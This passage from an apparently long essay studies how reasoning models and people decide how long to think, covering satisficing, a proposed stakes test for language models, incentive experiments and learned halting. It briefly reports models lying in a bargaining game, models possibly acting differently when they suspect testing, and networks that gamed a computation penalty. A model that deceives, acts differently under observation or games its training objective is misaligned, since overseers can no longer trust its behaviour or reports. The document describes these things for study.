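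Other theorists have looked for conditions under which the regress settles. Thorstad describes proofs that the sequence of problems eventually reaches a limit, where the options already include every possible way of deliberating, and other proofs that all the problems above a certain level lead to the same action. He finds these solutions remote from what real decision makers face. Each level takes much more effort to think about than the one below, and the benefit of going further soon shrinks.

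Conlisk's more practical advice to economists is to study P and F(P), at least at first, and leave the rest of the sequence alone. He also considers whether people might learn the right amount of effort from experience, without calculating it. They would need to face a long series of problems that all had the same best amount of effort. A stakes test breaks that condition by changing how much effort is best. A system that had learned from experience to take 16.1 steps, the best number at stakes of 1, would have had no chance to learn to take the 62.1 steps that are best at stakes of 100.

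One reply to the regress is that satisficing has it too, since a satisficer must choose an aspiration level and a way of choosing it. Mongin answers that a routine can stop the sequence. A firm might optimize up to some level and then keep whatever rule it has found. This may be very inefficient, but it does not require an endless series of calculations. If he is right, any real system that prices its thinking must rely somewhere on a routine it has not priced. The stakes test can show whether the stakes affect how long a system thinks about the decision in front of it, but it cannot show that the system prices everything.

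### Choosing when to satisfice

The economist Charles Manski has proposed a model that combines the two rules. The decision maker knows the lowest and highest payoffs an option could have, but not how likely each payoff is. The stakes, S, are the difference between the lowest and highest payoffs. She can choose an option at random for free, or pay a large fee to find the best one. She can also satisfice, which means setting an aspiration level and paying a smaller fee, q, to learn whether any option meets it. Then she can set a new level and try again.

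Without probabilities, she can't calculate an expected gain, so she chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case *regret*, which is the difference between the best payoff she could have had and what she ends up with after paying the fees. If she satisfices, she should set each aspiration level halfway between the lowest and highest payoffs still possible. With payoffs between 0 and 100, she first asks whether any option is worth at least 50. If so, she asks about 75, and if not, she asks about 25. Each question halves the remaining range, so she should plan to ask log₂(S/q) questions, rounded down.

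If each question costs 1, she should ask six when S is 100 and nine when S is 1,000. As in the exponential-error model, a tenfold rise in the stakes adds a few rounds of thinking. Higher stakes can also make her stop satisficing. Suppose finding the best option costs 10. When S is 100, six questions leave her with a regret of at most 7.6, so she should satisfice. When S is 1,000, her worst-case regret after nine questions is about 11, so she should find the best option instead.

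Manski's model removes part of Simon's objection, because the decision maker does not need to know any probabilities. She still needs to know the costs and the range of payoffs, and the model omits the cost of working out her plan, so the regress remains. She satisfices in the ordinary sense, setting aspiration levels and looking for options that meet them. But she would think longer if the stakes rose and less if each question cost more, so she would pass both the stakes test and the price test.

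## What a valid test must vary and hold fixed

Varying the price of computation as well as the stakes distinguishes a priced rule from an expected-loss satisficer, but it does not help with systems that do not respond to either the stakes or the price. A valid test of a language model therefore has to vary the stakes, the price of computation and the returns to thinking separately.

### What six systems would do

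Six kinds of system could plausibly determine how long a language model thinks. Three are the priced rule, the satisficer with a fixed standard of quality, and the expected-loss satisficer. A fourth always takes the same number of steps. A fifth learned a fixed trade-off between errors and computation in training and applies it whatever the prompt says. The sixth imitates the human writing it learned from, in which frightening situations go with long, careful passages, so alarming words make it write more whether or not this helps.

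The table shows how many steps each system would take after a single change to the exponential-error example. Before the change, the stakes are 1, the price is 0.01 per step, the returns to thinking are 0.1, and every system takes 16.1 steps.

| System | Stakes × 10 | Price × 10 | Both × 10 | Returns ÷ 10 | Alarming words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priced rule | 39.1 | 0 | 16.1 | 0 | 16.1 |
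| Fixed-quality aspiration | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 161 | 16.1 |
| Expected-loss aspiration | 39.1 | 16.1 | 39.1 | 161 | 16.1 |
| Fixed budget | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| Price fixed in training | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 0 | 16.1 |
| Imitator | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.1 | more |

The fixed-quality satisficer, the fixed budget and the model with a price from training respond identically to changes in stakes and price. Only varying the returns to thinking tells them apart. When each step does a tenth as much good, the satisficer takes 161 steps, the budgeted system stops at its usual 16.1, and the model with a price from training doesn't start. That model weighs error against computation just as a priced reasoner does, but the prompt cannot change how much weight it gives each, so a tester who varied only the stakes would mistake it for a satisficer.

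A real model's returns would not be known in advance, so it would have to try for a while before stopping. The zeros in the table therefore stand for short attempts.

### Problems on which thinking helps

A second pass doesn't help the dose checker if it never makes mistakes or makes the same mistake every time. To find the questions on which length matters, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, tested three sizes of the language model Qwen3 64 times on each question and sorted the questions by how often the model got them right. Length made little difference on questions the model answered correctly more than 75 percent or at most 25 percent of the time. It mattered mainly on the questions in between, which they call partially solvable.

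Such questions can be rare. The counts that He and colleagues report imply that only 23 of the 500 problems in a standard mathematics benchmark were partly solvable for the largest of the three models. A stakes test on the whole benchmark would consist mostly of problems where a priced reasoner has little reason to respond to the stakes.

Accuracy on the partly solvable questions was highest near the average length of the correct answers and lower for longer attempts. An attempt may be long because it is going badly, so this pattern doesn't show that the extra thinking caused the errors. To measure how thinking longer affects accuracy, a tester has to change the length directly, either by cutting the model off and asking for an answer or by making it continue after it would have stopped.

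Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, did the second of these. They took finished *reasoning traces* (the text a model generates before its answer), added a sentence telling the model to check everything again, and let it continue. When Google's Gemma 4 31B continued its traces this way on olympiad problems with irrelevant text in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 67.0 to 68.3 percent, and its average trace grew from 6,252 to 8,058 tokens.

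A tester can use figures like these to choose the stakes. At a price of 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens, the extra checking costs about 0.18 points and removes 1.3 percentage points of error, so it is worthwhile only at stakes above about 14. A priced reasoner would have no reason to add the checking if the stakes rose from 1 to 10, but it would if they rose to 100.

### Wording, length and tone

Telling a model that a child's life depends on its answer raises the stakes, but it also makes the prompt longer and more alarming, and may suggest that the answer is urgent. Each of these other changes can affect how much the model writes.

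Prompt length can have a large effect on the length of reasoning traces. Rodionov and colleagues gave five models the same problems with and without irrelevant material, such as passages from Shakespeare or an earlier, unrelated problem. The added material shortened traces by up to 74 percent. For Qwen3.5-27B, a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened them by 18 percent. A prompt asking for maximum effort lengthened traces by only 10 to 15 percent on average. With that prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's average trace length barely changed, from 28,771 tokens to 28,755.

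A few hundred words about a hospital ward could hide a real response to stakes, so every condition should use the same text and change only the number that sets the stakes. The maximum-effort prompt is also worth including as a comparison. If a model doesn't think longer even when asked to, its failure to respond to stakes is weak evidence about its stopping rule.

Irrelevant text also changed how confident models were. Rodionov and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its own partial solutions and asked how sure it was. It gave the highest rating to 62 percent of them when the prompt contained only the problem, and to 90 percent of the same solutions when about 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. A satisficer that stops at 95 percent confidence would stop sooner with the irrelevant text, although its standard had not changed. Alarming text might instead lower the model's confidence, which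 would make a satisficer with a fixed quality standard look sensitive to stakes. A tester can check for this by showing the model the same partial solution with high and low stakes and comparing its confidence.

The prompt's tone also affects how many tokens a model uses. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) compared different ways of wording the same programming task. Wording that stressed certainty multiplied reasoning tokens by 1.3 to 1.9, and instructions to think deeply multiplied them by 1.6 to 2.2. Repeating the task word for word made almost no difference. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), by contrast, nearly all the models used fewer tokens when the prompt conveyed time pressure. A medical emergency can suggest both care and haste, so a model that showed no overall change might be responding to both.

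Some experiments change the reward and the tone together. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) told the model GPT-OSS-20B in one condition that hedging when uncertain would be rewarded, and in another that confident, concise answers would be rewarded. The model's hidden reasoning was about 546 characters longer in the first condition. The reward for caution may have caused this, but so may the word "concise" in the other prompt.

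A test can change the size of the stakes without changing the tone by stating them as a number. An early example is *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), which promised ChatGPT and Llama 2 a tip of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a perfect response. A stakes test can do the same with penalties, pairing each one with a calm background story in some prompts and an alarming one in others. A priced reasoner should respond to the penalty, while an imitator should respond to the story. An imitator might also respond to a large number regardless of its units, so some prompts should state the same penalty in smaller units, for example as 100 hundredths of a point instead of 1 point.

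### Repeated sampling

The length of a model's trace can vary from run to run, and changing a single word can shorten it. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three small models trained on the outputs of a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, they took traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright", changed the first word to "To", kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue. On grade-school math problems, the smallest model wrote an average of 419 tokens after that point, compared with 1,461 when the first word was unchanged. Its accuracy fell only from 88.6 to 86.3 percent.

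The first word is a source of bias as well as noise. If a large penalty makes "Okay" a more likely opening, traces will get longer even if the model never weighs the penalty against anything. A tester who controls the model's output can force the same first word in every condition and check whether trace length still changes with the stakes. If it does, the change is harder to explain as a side effect of the first word. If it doesn't, that does not rule out priced computation, because the model could set a length at the outset and choose its first word to match.

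The number of runs a test needs depends on how much the length of the model's thinking varies between runs. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, ran three open models repeatedly on the same questions. At the recommended settings, the typical standard deviation of the logarithm of the token count ranged from 0.20 to 0.42. Using logarithms keeps a few very long traces from dominating the average. Five to 18 runs per question were enough to reduce the standard error to about 10 percent. Tests in which models use tools may need more runs, since *TokenCast* (2026) found wide variation in GPT-5.4's token use across 8 or 16 repeats of the same task.

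Each run should be a new conversation. Earlier problems can shorten later traces, as in *Reasoning Shift*, and a satisficer might adjust its aspiration level to the penalties it has already seen.

### Whether written stakes are real to the model

Nobody loses anything from a 100-point penalty that exists only in a prompt. A model that ignores the penalty might have a fixed standard, or imaginary points might give it no reason to change its behavior.

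Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, provide some evidence that the form of a written incentive matters. They varied incentives, framing and difficulty in 13,590 scenarios and measured how often six models manipulated others. In a bargaining game, each model had to state how much a resource was worth to it, and the penalty for lying was 0, 80 or 250 points. At 250 points, the penalty exceeded anything a lie could gain, and the five reasoning models almost stopped lying. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, hardly changed. In four other settings, the incentive only restated or scaled up a goal the model already had, and it had little effect.

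The bargaining points were imaginary too, but they changed which action was best. In a stakes test, the penalty should likewise be part of the scoring rule, because a remark that accuracy is important gives the model nothing to calculate with. But Zaman and colleagues studied manipulation, and models that consider a penalty when deciding whether to lie may not consider it when deciding how long to think.

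An insurance question can show whether a model uses the penalty at all. After answering, the model can give up 5 points to cancel any penalty for a wrong answer. With a 30 percent chance of error, the expected loss is 0.3 points at stakes of 1 and 30 points at stakes of 100, so insurance is worth buying only at the higher stakes. If the model buys it only then but thinks for the same time in both cases, it has used the stakes in deciding whether to insure but not in deciding how long to think. If it never buys insurance, unchanged thinking time is much harder to interpret.

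A model may also suspect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. Zaman and colleagues did not measure this, and no wording can rule it out. Or the model may be playing a person who wants to earn money. *Artificial Effort* (2026) addresses this by offering money both to a model with its standard persona and to one with a human persona.

Threats can change what a model answers as well as how long it thinks. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna to label people's characteristics from texts that sometimes lacked the necessary information. When they threatened to remove the model for low accuracy, it declined to give a gender in 49.8 percent of cases, down from 67.7 percent. A test of thinking time should therefore require an answer in every condition, so that changes in willingness to answer aren't confused with changes in effort.

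The price of computation is easier to make real. A tester can give the model ten problems and one limited supply of tokens, so that using tokens on one problem leaves fewer for the others. The tester then checks whether the model uses more tokens on whichever problem carries the largest penalty. Every condition should contain the same ten problems in the same order, because putting several problems in one prompt shortens traces by itself.

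### Whether tokens measure thinking

A longer trace may not contain more useful computation. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) estimated that more than 60 percent of the average trace was redundant for every model and benchmark tested. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the number of tokens had almost no correlation with a measure of how efficiently the reasoning led to an answer. Experiments on maze problems in *Performative Thinking?* (2025) suggested that trace length depends less on a problem's complexity than on how different the problem is from the training data.

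Other evidence does support using tokens to compare effort across problems. Arthur gave 120 people and seven reasoning models the same 160 questions, each asking which of two explanations better fitted a short story. Models generally used more tokens on the questions that took people longer, even after he controlled for question length. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. The study doesn't show whether extra tokens on the same problem represent extra thought.

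Tokens have a clear advantage in a stakes test because training or prompts that discourage long thinking usually count every token, useful or not. A priced rule should therefore economize on tokens even if many are redundant. Comparing each problem with itself at different stakes also removes much of the difficulty raised in *Performative Thinking?*, because the problem is equally unfamiliar at every level. An unusual penalty might still make the prompt less familiar, which is another reason to include a penalty in every condition and change only its size.

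The main safeguard is to record errors as well, since longer traces with no improvement in accuracy suggest padding. It also helps to count the tokens after the first candidate answer. In *Reasoning Shift*, irrelevant text shortened that part of Qwen3-32B's traces by 36 percent, but the part before the answer by only 12 percent. Checking seems to be the most flexible part of the trace, so higher stakes should affect it most.

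A tester with access to a model's internal calculations can also use the measure proposed in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026). A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and the measure is the share of tokens whose predictions keep changing until the late layers. A setting that allows more thinking is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Models in *ReasonLab* (2026) used only 7 to 20 percent of the tokens that a medium setting allowed. Such settings also differ between companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that average token counts at the lightest settings differed by two orders of magnitude. A tester should therefore compare each model with itself.

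### A complete design

A test of one model could use 200 problems, each with a single answer that a program can check. More thinking reduces error quickly on 100 of them and about a tenth as fast on the other 100. The tester measures these rates beforehand by cutting traces short at several points and extending them past their usual end. The two groups should have prompts of similar length, and the model should be about equally accurate on both when it answers without thinking.

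The high-return problems should also be partly solvable. The benchmark in *To Think or Not to Think* implies that finding 100 such problems would mean screening about 2,200 candidates, so it makes sense to start with a harder collection. Questions about obscure facts can supply some of the low-return problems.

The model loses no points for a right answer and 1, 10 or 100 points for a wrong one. It also loses either 0.1 or 1 point per 1,000 tokens of thinking. The background story is either calm or alarming, but both versions have the same number of tokens and neither affects the score. Each of the 200 problems appears in all 12 combinations, with ten new conversations per combination, for a total of 24,000 runs. Half of the runs state every amount in points and half in hundredths of a point. The output limit is far above what the model normally uses.

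If each step in the exponential-error example is 100 tokens, a priced rule would use these numbers of tokens on the high-return problems:

| Price per 1,000 tokens | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1,610 | 3,910 | 6,210 |
| 1 point | 0 | 1,610 | 3,910 |

The actual predictions should come from the measured returns, but the pattern should be the same. Raising the penalty and the price tenfold together moves one cell down and one to the right, and the number of tokens stays the same. For the price to have a fair chance of working, the model needs access to a count of the tokens it has used. If the tester controls the output, they can insert a running count in every trace at regular intervals. Without it, a model that ignores the price may be doing so only because it lacks an accurate count.

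The main outcome is the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, and the other outcomes are the error rate and the number of tokens after the first candidate answer. Separate runs include the insurance question, the maximum-effort prompt, and the confidence check on identical partial solutions.

Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.42, the highest that Arthur found at recommended settings, and the effect of stakes varies between problems with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a guess. The 100 high-return problems then give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 9 percent difference in length between penalties of 1 and 100. Doubling the number of problems would lower that detectable difference to about 6 percent, but doubling the number of runs per problem would hardly change it. The tester should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole problems, as Liu and colleagues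 did, because runs on the same problem are not independent.

The result would support a priced rule if higher penalties led to longer traces and fewer errors, a higher price shortened the traces, and raising both tenfold changed trace length by less than 10 percent. If the penalty had these effects but the price had none, an expected-loss aspiration would be the better explanation, provided the model could track its token use. Either conclusion would be weaker if a higher penalty also made the model less confident in the same partial solution.

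If the penalty changed trace length by less than 10 percent, with the whole 95 percent confidence interval inside that range, the next step would be to check the insurance question and the maximum-effort prompt. If the model responded to both, and the price also had no effect, results on the low-return problems would distinguish between the remaining explanations. Much longer traces on these problems would point to a fixed standard of quality, traces of equal length to a fixed budget, and much shorter traces to a price fixed in training. This comparison is less secure than the others because the two groups contain different problems. An imitator could be recognized by its longer traces after the alarming story at every penalty, with no matching fall in errors.

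## What raising the stakes does to people

For decades, economists have varied how much people earn for correct answers, and their experiments provide a check on the stakes test. People care about money, and a good test should detect that. But the result depends on the task, how far the stakes rise, and whether the experimenter measures effort or accuracy.

### Where people stop searching

Dean, Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin ran the experiment with sums written out in words, which were worth about $4 on average. A final choice reveals little about the search behind it, so the researchers let 76 students change their selection as often as they liked. They then paid each student the sum selected at a random moment within two minutes. Because the students did not know the moment in advance, they had an incentive to keep the best sum found so far selected. Their clicks therefore show which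 values they held when they kept searching and when they stopped.

Most students moved from lower values to higher ones, as people would if they worked out one sum at a time. The researchers kept the 68 students whose choices fitted this pattern clearly better than random clicking would, and estimated a threshold for each version of the task. The thresholds matched about 86 percent of decisions to stop or continue when the sums had three operations and about 78 percent when they had seven, compared with 50 percent for random stopping. A personal time limit explains the data less well, because students who found a high value right away stopped quickly.

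| Number of options | Threshold, three operations | Threshold, seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

Optimal search explains the lower thresholds for longer sums, but not the higher thresholds when there are more options. The researchers suggest that people may bring a habit from everyday life, where they learn what is available by looking through a large selection. In the experiment, though, participants had already seen a graph of how the values were distributed.

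The payment rule is also a small test of stakes sensitivity. As the two minutes pass, the random moment is more likely to be over already, so a better sum found late is less likely to count. This reduces the benefit of further search just as smaller prizes would, so a searcher who follows priced computation should lower her threshold. Given how the values were distributed, the best threshold falls by about $2.80 each time the chance that further search will count halves. The researchers found little evidence that thresholds fell this way. Of the comparisons that could contradict each rule, 24 percent contradicted a fixed threshold and 32 percent contradicted a falling one.

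In another version of the experiment, with 22 students, only the final choice counted, so late discoveries kept their full value. Thresholds should have been higher, and they were in four of the six versions of the task. So the students responded more clearly to the effort of searching than to what they could still earn by searching. But few people would work out such a subtle incentive, so a much larger and more obvious change in the stakes is a fairer test.

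### A month's income for a right answer

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this kind on 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Some could earn a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer, and others 13,000 shillings, more than the median participant's monthly income. The researchers randomly assigned the stakes to whole sessions and reminded everyone of the amount just before the questions.

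The questions covered four well-known reasoning errors. The first set came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10. The second set asked for a probability, such as the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. People tend to overestimate it because they neglect how rare the disease is. In the third set, students chose which cards to turn over to check a rule. The fourth tested *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. The second and third sets each had an abstract version and a more intuitive one.

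The table shows the results for all but the anchoring questions. Times are averages per question, and changes are from low to high stakes.

| Task | Seconds at low stakes | Change in time | Errors at low stakes | Change in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 | +35% | 62% | −9.9 |
| Rare conditions, as percentages | 303 | +47% | 89% | +2.7 |
| Rare conditions, as counts of people | 369 | +52% | 75% | −7.5 |
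| Card rule, numbers and colors | 175 | +30% | 81% | +4.8 |
| Card rule, drinking ages | 106 | +28% | 41% | −2.8 |

Students spent significantly longer on every task when the stakes were high, but they made significantly fewer errors only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. On the anchoring questions, they took 24 percent longer, but the irrelevant number influenced them about as much as it did at low stakes. Each extra point in that number raised their estimates by 0.49 at low stakes and 0.51 at high stakes.

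Across all tasks, people spent 39 percent more time. Accuracy on the five tasks in the table rose by 3.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The evidence against an improvement is strongest for the two abstract tasks, where Enke and colleagues could rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points. For the more intuitive versions, they could rule out only gains of more than 14 to 18 points, so a moderate improvement is still possible.

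The gap between effort and accuracy surprised experts too. Enke and colleagues asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students to forecast the results. On average, they expected the higher stakes to increase time by 40 to 60 percent, which was somewhat too high, and accuracy by about 25 percent. Of the accuracy forecasts that fell outside the margin of error, 90 percent were too high.

### Why the extra effort helped so little

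Enke and colleagues think that most of these problems require people to look at them in the right way, which trying harder does not easily achieve. The Cognitive Reflection Test is an exception because anyone who doubts the tempting answer can check it. In the exponential-error model's terms, returns to thinking are low on most of the tasks. Among students with the same stakes, an extra minute on a question was associated with an increase in accuracy of only about one percentage point.

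Even such a small return could justify much more thinking at the higher stakes. Each student answered two questions for a bonus, but only one, chosen at random, counted. If the extra minute caused the extra point of accuracy, it was worth about 0.65 shillings at low stakes and 65 shillings at high stakes. A student who earns the median income of 12,000 shillings a month by working 40 hours a week makes a little over 1 shilling per minute. By this rough measure, another minute of thinking earned less than a minute of work at low stakes, but more than fifty times as much at high stakes. Yet the students added only 72 seconds per question on average, and nobody used all the time available. They may have found thinking very tiring, been too sure of their answers, or believed that more thought would not help, but Enke and colleagues could not tell which.

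At the end of the experiment, the students rated their confidence in their answers. These ratings hardly changed with the stakes, which also makes the longer times harder to interpret. The students may have realized that the extra work had not helped. But a satisficer who stops at a fixed level of confidence could produce the same pattern if high stakes made her doubt each partial answer and so take longer to reach that level. The confidence check proposed for language models would help distinguish these explanations.

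### When higher stakes improve accuracy

Other experiments use tasks on which effort clearly helps. Many of them test *rational inattention*, the economic theory that people choose how much to learn before acting so as to maximize their expected payoff minus the cost of learning. This is a form of priced computation, and the general theory puts almost no restrictions on the cost of learning.

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed 52 people screens of 100 red and blue balls and asked whether 49 or 51 of the balls were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could find the answer by counting carefully. A correct answer on the question that determined payment gave a 5, 40, 70 or 95 percent chance of winning $40. Each person answered 50 questions at each reward level. Accuracy rose from 67 percent at the lowest reward to 75 percent at the highest, a difference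 too large to be chance. This contradicts the idea that people have a fixed amount of attention regardless of the reward.

The results also contradict the most popular formula for the cost of learning, which makes it proportional to the reduction in uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy. In this task, the formula implies that each additional 5 points of reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. Accuracy was 67 percent at a reward of 5, which means odds of about 2 to 1. The formula therefore predicts odds of 4 to 1 at 10, 8 to 1 at 15, and more than 500,000 to 1 at 95, where the actual odds were 3 to 1.

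The exponential-error model also predicts a stronger response to stakes than people show. It makes the error remaining when a person stops inversely proportional to the stakes, so raising the reward from 5 to 95 should cut errors from 33 percent to less than 2 percent, but they fell only to 25 percent. Averaging over people who differ in how much effort attention takes can make the response look weaker than it is for each person, but that does not seem to explain the whole gap. Dean and Neligh compared each person's accuracy at pairs of reward levels with what the entropy formula predicted. People responded significantly less than predicted in 66 of 221 comparisons, and significantly more in only 8.

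Some people were right about half the time whatever the reward, which is no better than guessing. Others were almost always right even when the reward was 5, and a third group improved a great deal as the reward rose. The first two groups would both fail a stakes test. For the first group, even the highest reward may not have been worth the effort of counting, and the second had almost no errors left to remove.

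In another experiment, Dean and Neligh raised the value of paying attention without changing the payoffs of the original options. They asked 28 people to choose between a certain 50 points and a gamble that paid 52 or 55 points if 51 balls were red, and 30 or 40 if 49 were. Participants could gain very little by looking closely, and when 51 balls were red, they chose the gamble 28 percent of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing if 51 were. With this option available, participants chose the gamble 56 percent of the time when 51 balls were red. The new option gave them a reason to look closely, and those who did could see when the gamble was the better choice. A model in which people see the balls with a fixed amount of noise cannot explain this increase, because under that model an added option could only draw choices away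 from the gamble.

### Measuring the size of the response

In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data on rewards and accuracy together with data from other experiments. If attention is fixed, accuracy should be the same at every reward. They tested this prediction and measured how large the differences were. One measure is the most that people could have gained at one reward level by being as accurate as they were at another, as a share of the highest possible payoff. For the colored balls, this was 8.6 percent, which people would have gained on the questions with a reward of 5 if they had been as accurate as they were at a reward of 95.

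The measure is especially informative for an experiment in which 81 people did two tasks for the same range of rewards. In one, they had to say whether a screen showed 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots. Caplin and colleagues' figures imply that accuracy rose from about 48 percent in the lowest quarter of rewards to 71 percent in the highest. In the other, they had to identify which of five sizes an angle was, and accuracy was about 45 percent in the lowest quarter and 44 percent in the highest. The potential gain was 24 percent for the dots and 2 percent for the angles.

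The same people would therefore pass a stakes test based on accuracy when they count dots and fail it when they judge angles. Caplin and colleagues suggest that counting carefully improves accuracy, while looking longer at an angle does not. If so, the failure on angles reflects the task and is weak evidence about how people decide when to stop. But accuracy alone cannot show whether people tried harder on the angles when the reward was higher, so a test of stopping rules has to record time as well. In Nairobi, students spent 30 percent longer on the abstract card problem when a month's income was at stake, but their accuracy did not improve. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have concluded that they did not respond to the reward, and one who measured only time might have assumed that they reasoned better.

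A test of stakes sensitivity also needs a wide range of stakes. In a task on shapes that Caplin and colleagues reanalyzed, raising the reward from 1 point to 32 increased accuracy from 63 to 68 percent. Accuracy did not differ detectably between 2 points and 8, although the experiment recorded more than 32,000 choices. The Nairobi students likewise spent about as long on questions that paid no bonus as on those that paid 130 shillings, though everyone answered the unpaid questions first, so practice or fatigue may have affected that comparison. A test limited to those two levels would have missed the strong stakes sensitivity that appeared at 13,000 shillings.

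Reporting the size of the response avoids calling the same people sensitive in one test and insensitive in the other. If each tenfold rise in the bonus had the same proportional effect, the 39 percent increase in the students' thinking time would amount to about 18 percent per tenfold rise. Their accuracy would change by less than 2 percentage points per tenfold rise.

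## Which stopping rules training builds into neural networks

Economists have to infer from behavior what participants in their experiments were trying to achieve. A neural network's developers write its training objective, so anyone who reads the objective can see whether it penalizes computation. But the objective alone doesn't settle how the trained network will behave. In most designs, the developers set the size of the penalty before training, and the network never receives the penalty or the stakes as an input. A stakes test can therefore show no response even if the objective penalized both errors and computation throughout training.

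### A price on every step

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced an influential form of *learned halting*, in which a network learns how many steps to compute before it answers. The method adds a halting unit to a network that applies the same operation repeatedly. After each step, the unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network stops when the total of these numbers reaches 0.99. Its answer is an average of the answers from every step, weighted by the halting numbers, with the last weight adjusted so that the weights add up to 1. If the unit produces 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the network stops after three steps and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

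The 0.99 looks like an aspiration level, but it has nothing to do with the chance of being right. The network learns what halting numbers to produce, and it can stop after one step by producing 0.99 at once, however poor its answer is. What restrains it is a price in the training loss:

training loss = prediction loss + τ × ponder cost

The ponder cost is the number of steps plus the last weight, or 3.5 in the example. The constant τ corresponds to c, the price of computation, and the scale of the prediction loss sets the stakes. Graves added the penalty because without it a network tends to run for as many steps as it can on each input.

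The exact form of the computation penalty matters. Graves also tried penalizing the average stopping time, treating each halting number as a chance of stopping. The networks learned to get around this by producing a first number just below the threshold, then zeros for many steps, and finally a number large enough to stop. With a first number of 0.98 and a stop at step ten, the average stopping time is only 1.18 steps, although the network computes ten. The tenth answer gets little weight in the average of the answers, but the networks made their final outputs so large that they dominated it anyway.

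In one experiment, the network received 64 numbers, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and had to determine whether the number of 1s was odd. Graves trained 20 networks at each of many values of τ. Networks without the halting unit were wrong almost 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With the halting unit and a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5 percent. Lower values of τ led to more steps and fewer errors. Since only the ratio of stakes to price matters, a tenfold cut in τ sets the same trade-off as a tenfold rise in the stakes. The experiment was therefore in effect a stakes test of the training process, and its results were those expected of a priced rule.

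Any one of the trained networks would fail the same test. Graves had to train another network with a different τ to change the trade-off. He listed this as a weakness and hoped later work would find ways to set and adapt the trade-off automatically.

Another of his experiments helps distinguish these networks from satisficers with a fixed standard of quality. He trained networks to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. They took extra steps at the spaces between words, and more at commas and full stops. But in a passage containing two ID numbers, a network took no extra steps on the digits, where further computation could not improve its guesses. A satisficer that required a low chance of error would have kept computing on those digits until it reached its limit. The network stopped early, as a system with a penalty on computation fixed in training should, although a single passage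 is thin evidence.

### A prior over stopping times

Graves found that his networks were very sensitive to τ and that there was no obvious way to choose it. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced this price with a *prior*, an initial expectation about when the network will stop. After each step, PonderNet produces a chance of stopping there, and in use it stops at random with that chance. The prior has the same chance, g, of stopping at every step, so it expects 1/g steps on average. The training loss is

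average prediction loss + β × (divergence from the prior)

where the divergence measures how far the network's distribution of stopping times is from the prior's, and β sets how much this matters.

Banino and colleagues argued that using as few steps as possible is not necessarily a good objective. A prior encourages the network to try different stopping times during training, while still discouraging it from taking longer than expected. They also pointed out that β and τ have different effects. But PonderNet does contain a price, which becomes visible when the divergence is written out. Apart from a constant, it equals

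(average number of steps) × ln(1/(1 − g)) − (entropy of the stopping time)

where the entropy measures how unpredictable the stopping time is. The first term is a price per step. With g = 0.1 and β = 0.01, each additional step adds about 0.001 to the loss. The second term rewards the network for varying when it stops, which Graves's loss does not do.

This explains some of their results. On the task of counting ones, the network settled at about three steps even with a prior of ten. Of the priors they tried, only g = 0.9, which expects about one step, prevented the network from learning the task. At that setting, the penalty per step is about 22 times as high as at g = 0.1.

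PonderNet also took more steps on harder problems. When Banino and colleagues trained it on inputs with up to 48 nonzero numbers and tested it on inputs with 49 to 96, the number of steps rose to about five and it still got almost every answer right. The number of steps should not change in a stakes test, because β and g are both fixed before training ends and nothing in the input describes how much an error matters.

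Learned halting can also fail to adapt to the problem. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tested a PonderNet-style objective on binary addition, using transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that run the same layers repeatedly. In many runs, nearly all the probability ended up on one stopping point. If that point is the same for every problem, the network has a fixed budget, even if its training loss was designed to produce a variable one. Halting trained by reinforcement learning was more accurate and more stable.

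### Reinforcement learning with and without a length penalty

Most reasoning models stop thinking by producing a token that ends the reasoning trace, not through a separate halting unit. Reinforcement learning can change when they produce this token. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely, including the choice to stop.

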